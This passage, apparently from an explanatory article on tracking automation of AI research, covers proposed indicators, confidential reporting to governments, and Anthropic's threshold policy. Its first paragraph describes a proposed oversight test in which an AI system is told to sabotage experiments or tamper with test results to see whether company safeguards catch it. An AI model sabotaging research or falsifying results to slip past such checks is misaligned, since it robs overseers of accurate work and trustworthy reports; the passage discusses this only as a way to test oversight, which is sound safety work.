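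Companies can also test their oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest telling an AI system to sabotage experiments or tamper with test results in a realistic copy of the company's research environment, then measuring how often the company's safeguards catch it. This would show whether anyone was likely to notice such behavior, but not how often AI systems try it unprompted.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast the loop is running. Besides AI's share of technical advances, they want to know how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing, how much companies spend on research in total, adjusted for changes in salaries and the price of compute, and how they divide that spending between people, data, experiments and AI agents.

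Some of the most useful information is also the most commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues give their highest sensitivity rating to how companies divide their compute and to AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to start a training run. They suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Publishing only the totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company pulling ahead. Governments would still need each company's figures, and independent auditors to check them, since a company that feared intervention might understate its automation.

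Even accurate indicators could give too little warning. Most of them measure automation that has already happened, and they could barely change when research speeds up sharply. For example, if AI did 98% of research tasks and people did the 2% that limited overall progress, automating those last tasks would raise the indicator by only two percentage points but suddenly make research much faster.

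Companies also have to decide in advance what they will do when an indicator reaches a worrying level. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, happening in one year, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 in its private report attracted attention. The baseline matters because progress had already sped up in 2024. Anthropic has also reported other measures, such as staff productivity and its ability to oversee AI agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that the company has not proposed levels of these measures that would trigger limits.
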